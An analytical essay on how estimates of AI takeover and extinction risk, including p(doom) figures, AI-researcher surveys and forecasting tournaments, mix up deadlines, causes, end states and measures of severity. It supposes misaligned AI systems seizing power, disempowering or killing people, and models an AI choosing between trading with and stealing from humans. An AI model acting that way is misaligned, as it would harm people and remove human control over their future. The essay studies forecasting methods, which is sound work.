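In 2026 someone asked Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, how likely human extinction was in the next ten years. Shlegeris put the chance of AI takeover in that period at about 35% and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25%. Multiplying the two gives about 9%, which looks like the answer to the question.

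The 9% in Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research is the chance that AI systems take over in the next ten years and that humanity dies out as a result within 300 years of the takeover. The chance that a takeover causes extinction within the next ten years could be much lower. For example, if a takeover were equally likely in each of the ten years and extinction always followed five years later, only takeovers in the first half of the decade would count, and the chance would be about 4%. The chance of extinction from a takeover at any date could be higher than 9%, since the 35% chance of takeover covers only the next ten years.

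Expected deaths raise the same problem. Multiplying 35% by Greenblatt's estimate that about half of humanity would die after a takeover gives about 17%, or some 1.4 billion people, but Greenblatt sets no deadline for those deaths. Shlegeris said takeover was the main reason he expected massive loss of life in the next decade, so he evidently expects many of the deaths within that time, but the two percentages aren't enough to calculate how many.

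Deadlines also change when people repeat a forecast. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him accurately but then describes the claim as a greater than 10% chance by 2030, when the decade he meant ends in 2036. If the risk were 10% over the whole decade and the same in every year, the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 4%, so the restatement more than doubles the probability for that period.

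Forecasts that state a date show how much it matters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast disasters of specified sizes. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe of any origin by 2050 at 8.5%. The project also forecasts smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths, and people would still be alive to check those forecasts.

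A person can give a low probability of doom by one date and a high probability by a later one without contradicting themselves. One commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* described people who think that today's language models will not lead to human-level AI, but that such AI would be hard to align once built. They might give a low probability of doom before 2030 and a high one before 2100.

### When severity gets into the probability

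Levin is one of the forecasters who expect a takeover to kill either few people or almost everyone. In 2026, Levin estimated a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or that a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like captivity, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Levin added that this comes to about 89% expected deaths conditional on takeover.

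Levin gives no derivation, but a simple calculation reproduces the number. If everyone dies in the 29 points and half of humanity dies in the 8 points, expected deaths come to 29 + 4 = 33 points. Dividing that by the 37 points in which more than 1% of people die gives 33/37, or 89%.

If this reconstruction is right, the calculation treats "takeover" and "more than 1% of people die" as the same event, but either could happen without the other. An AI system might seize power with few deaths, and that future would be among the 63 points that the division leaves out. The 37 points might also include futures without a takeover, for example if an AI system released a pathogen and lost the struggle that followed.

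Expected deaths given takeover depend heavily on which outcomes count as takeovers. If 13 of the 63 points were nearly bloodless takeovers, the figure would fall to 33/50, or 66%. If 29 of them were, it would be 33/66, or 50%, the same as Greenblatt's. If 3 of the 8 intermediate points were failed takeover attempts that each killed half of humanity, removing them would raise the figure to about 93%.

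The 89% is about right if bloodless takeovers are too rare to matter, as Levin might argue because people would fight back. But the calculation assumes that they are, so it cannot be evidence for the claim. Greenblatt's 50% is an average over all takeovers, including those that kill hardly anyone, so the gap between 50% and 89% is partly due to the forecasters' different denominators.

Levin's first category also combines two end states: extinction, and the survival of a remnant of humanity in captivity, permanently disempowered. The difference between them barely affects the number of deaths, but it means that the category's 29% is only an upper limit on Levin's probability of extinction.

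Severity also enters when a forecaster estimates how much AI systems will control. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff estimates the risks of superhuman AI from comparable past cases, such as what happened to other species after humans arrived. Depending on the comparison and the method of averaging, the estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages of about 0.03% to 4%. Estimates for AI control over the resources humans now hold are much higher, from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%.

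The second set of figures mostly measures shares rather than probabilities. An expected share of 20% could mean a one in five chance that AI systems take everything, or a certainty that they end up with a fifth. The first is a serious risk of takeover, while the second might leave people firmly in charge. Freitas-Groff partly recognises this problem, noting that one input, the chance that a major invention transforms society, is a probability while the others are shares.

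Freitas-Groff expects the total existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, to lie between the two ranges. That is plausible, but the total could exceed the range for control. If AI systems took half of all resources in 40% of futures and none in the rest, and half were enough to disempower people permanently, their expected share of resources would be 20%, but the chance of disempowerment would be 40%.

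Calculations of lives saved need the same care. Sienicki and Sienicki write the expected loss from an event as its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens, and that average loss depends on the end state. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) argues that reducing "x-risk" by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. His arithmetic works because he restricts the term at the start to extinction caused by AI. It could fail completely under the usual, broader meaning of existential risk. In the worked table, preventing 0.1 points of gradual handover that would have ended in comfortable disempowerment might save no lives, though it would preserve humanity's influence over its future.

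### What "p(doom)" leaves out

Many people reduce all of this to one number, *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as a subjective probability of existentially catastrophic outcomes, and notes that the scenarios it covers vary and that there is no standard way to calculate it.

The forecaster in the worked table could give at least five values for p(doom) without changing any beliefs. The value is 3% if "doom" means extinction, 4.5% if it means extinction or collapse, 8% if it means AI takeover, 13% if it means extinction or disempowerment, and 14.5% if it means any permanent end state.

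People use the word "doom" in different ways. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction. According to PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, the term most often refers to AI taking over but can also cover mass death from a new biological weapon or social collapse after a cyberattack. In the informal *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. A contributor to *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey for low P(doom)* writes that many people would not call a strong form of permanent disempowerment "doom", although it falls under Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

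Public estimates that sound comparable therefore often describe different events. The first three in this table are as Axios reported them in September 2026.

| Forecaster | Estimate | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | Not reported |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not reported |
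| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | 46% | Irreversible damage to humanity's future | Within ten years of powerful AI |

The figures don't reliably rank these four people by pessimism. Christiano's is the highest and Hubinger's is near the bottom, but Hubinger's is for the most extreme event and has a firm deadline. Christiano's probability of that event could easily be lower than Hubinger's.

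Even one person's figures can vary with the source. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Hinton at 50%, while Axios reports 10–20%. Harford quotes him as calling a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" while adding that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

A second estimate from the same person can show how much of their p(doom) is extinction. Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put his p(doom) at about 12% on a podcast, and his probability of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. If doom includes extinction, extinction by 2050 makes up at least three-quarters of his p(doom). The corresponding share for Christiano is at most 20 out of 46, or 43%, although his total is almost four times as high. However, PauseAI notes that Buterin's entry on its list refers specifically to AI takeover. If the 12% does too, some of the extinction risk might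 fall outside it, and the share would be meaningless.

Some people also use p(doom) for only one initiating cause. One writer defines it as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone and puts it at 2.6%, but separately gives about 8% to other ways AI could soon cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who copied the 2.6% into a list of total AI risk estimates would leave out about three-quarters of the risk the writer estimates.

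A single number also hides how the forecaster treated futures that fit no known category. One reply to Christiano's estimates put 31% on doom, 36% on a good outcome and 33% on futures too strange for either label. The chance of doom would be 31% if all the strange futures turned out well, 64% if they all turned out badly, and 46% if they split in the same proportion as the rest. Most people who report a single p(doom) have made a choice like this without mentioning it.

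In the discussion of *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one commenter compared a probability of this kind to an average. Two people who each report an average of seven will probably assume that they agree, even if their lists have no numbers in common. Another commenter thought "What's your P(AI takeover)?" a perfectly reasonable question and objected only to "doom", because it could mean takeover, extinction, extinction due to takeover or the loss of all future value. The second view seems better, partly because refusing to give any numbers would prevent people from checking whether a forecaster's beliefs are consistent, which Christiano's separate figures allow them to do.

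Even separate figures for each end state would be ambiguous if they didn't specify how much effort people make to prevent it. Christiano's 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over accounts for his expectation that people will try to prevent it. He said the chance would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort, though he thought "no effort" was hard to define. Two people with the same view of the technology can therefore report 15% and 50% if one accounts for what companies and governments are likely to do and the other assumes they do nothing.

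## What surveys show when questions combine mechanisms and end states

Christiano could correct people who misread his estimates, but survey respondents rarely can, because readers see only an average of many answers to a question somebody else wrote. If the question covered several events at once, readers can't tell from the average how likely respondents thought each event was.

### Three questions for AI researchers

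*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the survey, and about 15% of the researchers contacted took part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which makes it less likely that worried researchers were keener to answer. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey.

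Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All three asked what probability the respondent put on a particular cause leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a deadline.

| Question | Cause named | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
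|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Century | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In one passage, Grace and colleagues describe the last column as the share who gave more than 10%, while a chart in the same paper has "10% or higher". The chart must be right, because if 51% of people had given more than 10%, the median for the control question would be above 10%.

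The deadline made little difference. If the groups are comparable, the researchers as a whole placed almost 90% of the risk within the next century.

Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. Terrorists could also use AI to build a pathogen, or a dictator could use obedient AI to take power permanently. Anyone with consistent beliefs must therefore give at least as high a probability on the general question as on the control question, but the researchers as a group gave a higher one on the control question.

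### Chance and round numbers

Nobody saw more than one of the three questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The people who got the control question might have been more pessimistic, but random assignment makes a large difference of this kind unlikely. The standard deviation was 23 percentage points for the general question and 26 for the control question. With groups of this size, chance would typically move the two means about 1.2 points apart. They are 3.2 points apart, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred tries.

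AI Impacts had also asked both questions in 2022, in a much smaller survey where only about 150 people answered each. The medians were again 5% and 10%, and the means were 15.7% and 20.5%. With so few answers, this result would be weak evidence alone, but it makes the 2023 result less likely to be a fluke.

The medians look so far apart because people asked for a probability tend to choose round numbers such as 5%, 10% or 20%. Few choose 7%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and the median was 5%. On the control question, 51% did, and the median was 10%. If about 40 more of the 1,321 people who got the general question had answered 10% instead of 5%, the medians would have been equal.

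So the doubling of the median exaggerates a small difference. The gap of four percentage points in the last column could easily be due to chance. But rounding affects both questions in much the same way, so it doesn't explain the gap between the means.

Critics also worry that people who type "5%" may really have a tiny chance in mind. In a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that a researcher who thought the risk was one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1%, and that researchers who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This reply is reasonable for the median, but Karger's result shows how much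 the form of a question can matter when people have no settled number in mind.

### How naming a mechanism raises an estimate

People may also find an outcome more likely when a question names a way it could happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a theory of this effect in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true, when the alternative is B, is

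P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Now suppose that A is a broad description and that A₁ and A₂ are narrower ones that together cover exactly the same cases. The theory's central assumption is that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Spelling out the parts of an event, which Tversky and Koehler call *unpacking*, can only add support. For example, if "AI ruins humanity's future" has a support of 10 and "it does not" has 90, the judged probability is 10%. Someone who hears "AI ruins humanity's future through loss of control, terrorism or war" might find support of 8, 6 and 4 for the three parts. The total of 18 raises the judged probability to 18/108, or about 17%, although the longer description covers nothing new.

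In one of their experiments, Stanford students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen person who had died the previous year had died from particular causes. Those who judged "natural causes" as a single category gave it 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. The gap was smaller when students estimated the percentage of all deaths due to these causes instead of the probability for one person (56% against 67%).

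The theory predicts that estimates for several specific causes will add up to more than the estimate for the general one. The survey found a stronger effect, in which a single specific cause got a higher estimate than the general one. The theory allows this because support depends on the wording. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had published an example in 1983. One group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that deadly, and gave higher figures, although the first group's question already covered every such flood.

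Unpacking the alternatives to an outcome, by listing them separately, lowers the probability people give that outcome, and the survey may contain an example of this too. Besides the three extinction questions, Grace and colleagues asked everyone to suppose that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the general question. Sampling can't explain much of the gap, since the people who answered the general question also answered this one. Support theory predicts the gap, because the question listed four alternatives to an extremely bad outcome.

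Grace and colleagues instead note that the medians are close, and suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents imagined were extinction or something like it. The means fit this interpretation less well. Some respondents may have classed comfortable but permanent disempowerment as "on balance bad", in which case the lower figure would partly reflect a different view of severity.

### The car that would not start

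Lists have the opposite problem, because people underestimate whatever a list leaves out. Engineers use *fault trees*, diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how people judge probabilities from these diagrams.

Their tree covered the reasons a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. People who saw the complete tree assigned about 8 failures to "all other problems" and about 39 to the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism combined.

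A second group saw a tree without those three branches, so the 39 failures should have moved to "all other problems", raising it to about 47. The group instead assigned it 14 and spread the rest over the branches they could see.

Experienced garage mechanics also underestimated what was missing, though less severely. Their figure for other problems rose by about half as much as it should have. People also assigned more failures to the same problems when the tree showed them as two branches instead of one, as support theory would later predict. Adding detail to the tree without splitting branches had little effect.

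Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three of the explanations proposed for the missing-branch effect: availability (people don't think of the missing causes), ambiguity (they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to) and credibility (they trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important).

Given the survey results, either availability or credibility could explain the higher estimate on the control question. If the question's wording reminded researchers of a real danger they had overlooked, the 5% for the general question is too low. If they took the wording as a hint that experts consider loss of control the main danger, the 10% for the control question is too high.

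Studies of fault trees also suggest that if a survey question used a mixed list of pandemics, cyberattacks, AI takeover and "other", respondents would probably assign too little probability to "other". That category would include a gradual handover of decisions to AI, so the results would not show it separately.

### A possible misreading

A simpler explanation for the control question is that some researchers misread it. Grace's team asked for the joint probability that people can't control AI systems and that extinction or disempowerment follows. A hurried reader might instead assume that control has already failed and estimate the conditional probability of extinction or disempowerment, which could be much higher.

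A few people making this mistake could produce the whole gap. If one respondent in 20 answered 80% instead of 16%, the mean would rise by 3.2 points, which is the size of the gap. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered, which should catch a common misreading but could miss a rare one. The effect of naming a mechanism is still the better explanation, because experiments had shown it long before this survey and it predicts the direction of the gap. A version of the question beginning "Suppose that humans cannot control advanced AI" would show how much answers differ between the two readings.

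### Which end state the researchers had in mind

All three questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so none of the figures is an estimate of extinction alone. AI Impacts acknowledges that the survey doesn't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents mentioned other risks in written comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about problems other than extinction. AI Impacts says it chose the broader wording to include any outcome that is effectively the end of humanity, and warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

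*The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the 14.4% mean as AI researchers' estimate of "extinction risk within 100 years", but the survey question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean could be the same whether the researchers had in mind everyone dying or nobody dying.

Another question from Grace and colleagues raises a similar problem with severity. It asked 1,345 respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. Some scenarios are mechanisms, such as dangerous groups making powerful tools like engineered viruses, while an automated economy that leaves most people economically powerless is close to an end state. False information, such as deepfakes, came top, with 86% calling for substantial or extreme concern, against 73% for dangerous groups with powerful tools. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario may worry people because it is likely, because it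 would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers can't be used to tell these reasons apart. Engineered viruses could therefore rank below deepfakes even if every respondent thought the viruses were the greater threat to human survival.

Their paper also cites a 2022 survey of language processing researchers, in which 36% of 327 respondents thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The question sets a minimum severity by comparison with nuclear war but doesn't specify an end state, since humanity might or might not recover from such a war.

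### Fifty-nine readings of "disempowerment"

Researchers have continued to combine the two end states in one question. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Most attendees work on AI safety or other existential risks, and 59 attendees let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

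Several people gave incompatible explanations of what they had counted. One did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after careful reflection, still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind existed. Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, which excludes a deliberate handover to a successor species that keeps many human values. A third put the probability of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought that a disempowered future might not be bad.

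The first two respondents would probably leave out a world in which AI systems hold all the power and run things much as people would have wanted, and the third would probably include it. Suppose that two attendees both expect a 5% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of rule by AI systems that disregard human values, and a 15% chance of rule by AI systems that respect them. One would leave out the last outcome and answer 15%, and the other would include it and answer 30%, although they agree about the future.

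A fourth respondent found the term hard to define and wondered how much control most people have over their time even today. This respondent thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about and put most of their probability on the effects of new technology, such as nuclear war following a collapse of civilization. The question does not mention irreversible collapse, so respondents who feared it had to decide whether it counted.

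The question does not mention AI either, so the 25% covers extinction or disempowerment from any cause. The respondents had also already chosen to work on these risks. A commenter on the published results complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one school of thought, and had encouraged them to read memos that promoted some of its priorities. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Either way, the 25% isn't evidence that experts became five times as worried after 2023, when the AI researchers' median was 5%.

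The summit survey did separate the causes in another question, about where the community should direct more resources. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more for "AI-enabled human takeover", in which people use AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards directing fewer resources to takeover by misaligned AI. These answers do not show which kind of takeover attendees thought more likely, because an attendee may want more resources for a problem that others neglect. The question about probability did not distinguish the causes.

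*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version of the AI Impacts general question with an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers, and the median was in the 40% to 60% band. The paper attributes the gap partly to the self-selected audience and to two years of progress in AI. But the question had also changed, with respondents choosing from bands instead of typing a number, and the new version included the word "unimpeded" in brackets. If people took this to mean that nobody would try to slow AI or make it safer, they gave a conditional probability, much as Christiano did when he estimated the chance of takeover without any effort to prevent it.

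### Two groups, two horizons and two sets of outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute used much more precise definitions when it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. Eleven were sceptics, including nine *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The other 11 were experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read background material, made forecasts and argued with each other online and by video. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

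The institute defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or unrecoverable collapse. Collapse meant that, from some date before 2100, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median probability of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

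Then the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes. These were extinction caused by AI (intentionally, unintentionally or through misuse), a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The list combines causes with outcomes, but the institute worded the entries to be mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added. The median totals were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

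The second comparison changed both the outcome and the time horizon, so it does not show that the groups mostly agreed about AI and had been arguing about the word "extinction". Separating the two effects would require a third figure for each group, such as the chance of the wider outcomes by 2100, which the institute's headline results do not include.

According to the summary, the concerned group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. If the sceptics' 30% were spread perfectly evenly, only about 2% would fall before 2100. Counting the wider range of outcomes would then raise their estimate from 0.12% to about 2%, and extending the horizon would raise it from 2% to 30%. Each change would multiply the estimate by more than ten, but in percentage points nearly all the increase would come from the longer horizon.

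The concerned group's figure for the wider outcomes by 2100 is probably at least 20%, because those outcomes include extinction and most forms of collapse. With that figure, and with the sceptics' probability spread evenly over time, the groups would still be about 18 points apart over this century even if everyone used the wider list. The even spread is only an illustration. If a quarter of the sceptics' probability fell before 2100, their figure would be 7.5%, and the gap would be at least 12 points.

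The groups' other answers also suggest that timing matters more than the choice of outcomes. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in almost all economically relevant areas by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

This last question was as ambiguous as "disempowerment" at the summit. A commenter on the institute's post asked whether it covered humans who defer to AI advisers that represent their interests, or who choose AI successors to look after their resources. The commenter also found the report's focus on extinction confusing. Their probabilities were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, but they thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

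The institute's results are also hard to compare with the other surveys because it defines existential catastrophe as extinction or collapse, whereas AI Impacts and the summit organisers asked about extinction and disempowerment. A world of healthy people permanently ruled by machines would not count in the institute's forecasts for 2100, and it would count in the wider set only if those people were miserable.

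### Asking about each end state separately

A few surveys have asked about extinction alone. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median probability that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among experts on existential risk in general. Grace and colleagues cite these results as broadly in line with their own.

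The 2-point difference between the AI experts' 3% and the 5% on the century question is not an estimate of the risk of disempowerment, because different people answered the two questions, a year apart and with different instructions. The uncertainty around the experts' median also runs from about 0.5% to 10%, which is consistent with almost any division between the two end states.

A better comparison would randomly assign people from the same population to one of three questions: extinction, permanent disempowerment without extinction, or either one. If respondents were consistent, the first two averages would add up to the third. Support theory predicts a larger sum, because asking about the parts separately is a form of unpacking. Replacing the combined question with two separate ones might therefore raise the estimated total risk only because the wording changed.

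One way around this is to ask each person for the total probability first, then have them divide it among the end states. An attendee who answered 25% at the summit might split it into 5 points for extinction, 4 for irreversible collapse and 16 for permanent disempowerment. The fault-tree experiments suggest that the list should name collapse explicitly, because people would assign too little probability to an "other" category that included it. Since the attendees disagreed about what disempowerment means, the question would also have to specify whether it includes a comfortable life under AI systems that respect human wishes.

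## How the confusion distorts comparisons between scenarios

Two people could give every end state the same probability and still disagree about which scenario is worst if they measure severity differently. The usual measures are the number of deaths, the permanence of the damage, the loss of future value, and the amount of suffering.

### Four measures of severity

Deaths are the easiest harm to count, but a death toll leaves out the condition of the survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore reject mortality as the only measure of existential severity.

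Whether a catastrophe is permanent depends on the survivors' prospects, which the survivors may be unable to judge. Greaves imagines a totalitarian dictatorship that takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime impossible to remove, but only its inner circle knows this. Greaves prefers to date the catastrophe to the takeover. A later discovery that the hope was futile would be evidence of that catastrophe, not a new one.

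Greaves defines the value of humanity's future as what would be lost if everyone died at once without pain. She counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of that value in expectation, and considers either 90% or 50% a reasonable cut-off. This definition covers events that kill nobody suddenly, such as climate change that permanently lowers the number of people Earth can support but does not bring extinction any closer.

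How bad human extinction would be depends on ethical views. People who add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live usually conclude that early extinction would be enormously bad. The answer is less clear for people who judge outcomes by how they affect particular individuals. Some who give strong priority to reducing suffering, or who count the harm humans do to animals, may not think extinction bad at all.

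A catastrophe can cause an enormous loss of value without doing permanent damage. In another of Greaves's cases, a sadist creates a vast number of people this century, more than are expected to live after 2200, and all of them live in unrelieved torture. The sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal. The world has lost as much expected value as it would through extinction, but humanity's prospects after 2200 are undamaged. Greaves calls the case unrealistic and suggests that a definition could exclude it by requiring permanence.

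Suffering can also vary between scenarios with the same end state. *Not all extinctions are equal* (Akova, 2026) compares ten imaginary extinctions by how much suffering they involve, whether people consent, whether anyone designed the outcome, whether the decision was legitimate, and whether the extinction is reversible. In three of the ten, the last handful of people on Earth choose a mass sterilisation programme. The first programme works as planned, with mild symptoms. The second is faulty and kills everyone in severe pain, and the third is faulty but kills everyone painlessly. All three have the same mechanism and end state, but their suffering ranges from none to high.

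Akova argues that society should spend more on preventing the worse extinctions. How much more depends on the value of the lost future, which Akova deliberately leaves open. If someone expects a trillion future lives, the eight billion people who die in an extinction are less than 1% of the lives at stake. Unless that person gives suffering far more weight than happiness, the manner of death will barely affect how they rank extinction scenarios. It could matter a great deal to someone who cares mainly about people alive today.

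### An invented ranking

Suppose an engineered pandemic kills 20% of people, with a 2% chance that civilization never recovers. In a second scenario, AI systems take over without killing anyone, and the takeover is 90% likely to be permanent. In a third, people slowly hand over decisions to AI, 1% of them die of neglect along the way, and the loss of influence is 50% likely to be permanent.

| Scenario | Share of people killed | Chance of permanent loss | Expected loss of future value |
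|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 20% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Slow handover | 1% | 50% | 45% |
| Bloodless takeover | 0% | 90% | 81% |

The pandemic is the worst scenario and the takeover the mildest when they are ranked by deaths, but ranking them by permanence reverses the order. Calling a scenario "the worst" is therefore meaningless unless the measure is specified.

The last column assumes that any permanent loss destroys 90% of the future's value. That is a reasonable guess for a civilization that never recovers, but a debatable one for people who live comfortably under AI rule. If permanent powerlessness destroyed only 1% of the future's value, the expected loss would be 0.9% for the takeover and 0.5% for the handover, and the pandemic would again be the worst scenario. The takeover is worse than the pandemic on this measure if powerlessness destroys more than 2% of the future's value,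 so the pandemic ranks first only if powerlessness is almost harmless.

Even whether a scenario counts as an "existential catastrophe" depends on the cut-off. The takeover qualifies and the handover falls just short at Greaves's cut-off of 50%, but none of the three scenarios qualifies at 90%.

The table has no column for suffering because the descriptions don't specify it. The pandemic involves 1.6 billion deaths and the grief that follows. The takeover could involve no suffering, or more than any event in history, depending on how the AI systems treat people afterwards.

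The table also compares the scenarios as if each had already happened. Anyone deciding which one to work on needs their probabilities too. If a pandemic like this one were more than 45 times as likely as the takeover, it would contribute more to the total chance of permanent loss.

### Three faulty comparisons

Asking whether bioweapons or disempowerment is the bigger danger compares a mechanism with an end state. The hypothetical forecaster in the section on probability estimates gave an engineered pandemic and permanent disempowerment a 10% chance each, which makes them look equally serious, even though humanity recovers in 8 of the pandemic's 10 percentage points and in none of the disempowerment's. Comparing mechanisms with each other is clearer. In the forecaster's table, pandemics account for 2 percentage points of permanent loss, gradual handover for 6 and forcible takeover for 6.5.

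People may also judge severity by how violent a mechanism looks. The Chilean coup of 1973 was violent, but the country eventually returned to democracy, while a peaceful handover of decisions could be permanent. One of Akova's extinction scenarios involves no visible violence. A small group releases an odourless gas that instantly and painlessly kills everyone on Earth, including the group itself.

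Violence may even be a sign that the damage is less permanent. If, as Greenblatt expects, weaker AI systems kill more people, the survivors of a bloody takeover might have some chance of removing their rulers, while a bloodless takeover might mean that resistance was hopeless from the start. This is speculative, and it would not hold if the violence killed everyone who could resist.

The remaining mistake is to judge a mechanism only by its worst ending. Axios headlined its September 2026 explainer on AI risk "Here's how AI could kill us all", with a qualification about the worst fears coming true. The article also covers endings in which people survive.

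Economic reasoning suggests a takeover could have other endings. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, greedy AI system that is stronger than humans and chooses between trading with people and stealing from them. If people can move between rival AI systems, a system that steals too much drives them away and loses future income. If they are trapped with one system, it takes some of what they make but not everything. If they threaten to produce only enough to subsist on, theft stops being profitable.

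In each case, the system gains something from human work. If machines could produce everything more cheaply, people would gain nothing by threatening to stop working, and the system might have no economic reason to keep them alive. The model therefore gives reason to expect several possible endings, but no reason to expect a good one.

### Why recovery planning can look worthless

If people think of extinction as part of a mechanism, planning for what happens after the mechanism starts seems pointless. In January 2026, the AI safety researcher David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors on gradual disempowerment, was asked how societies could become more resilient to AI. Krueger (2026) replied in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that all other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He called for an international ban on developing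 more powerful AI systems.

The quoted statement is true, but it does not make resilience pointless, because resilience might affect whether humanity goes extinct. Krueger accepts that measures other than a ban may reduce the risk, though not to an acceptable level. His essay also treats two end states as one, since he expects that humanity could be "completely disempowered and go extinct". Resilience could still matter a great deal to people who survived disempowerment.

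Sienicki and Sienicki's formula for total risk shows how much is at stake. With Q as the chance of avoiding every permanent end state (E) after a catastrophe (C), it becomes

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Suppose that P(C) is 10%, Q is 80% and the last term is 1%. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.01, or 3%. Halving the chance of a catastrophe lowers the total to 2%, and so does raising Q to 90% through better response and recovery.

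Someone who believes that every such catastrophe ends in extinction sets Q to zero and gets a total of 11%. They then think that halving the chance of a catastrophe removes 5 percentage points of risk, when it removes only 1. If they also assume that Q cannot change, they think that better recovery would not reduce the risk.

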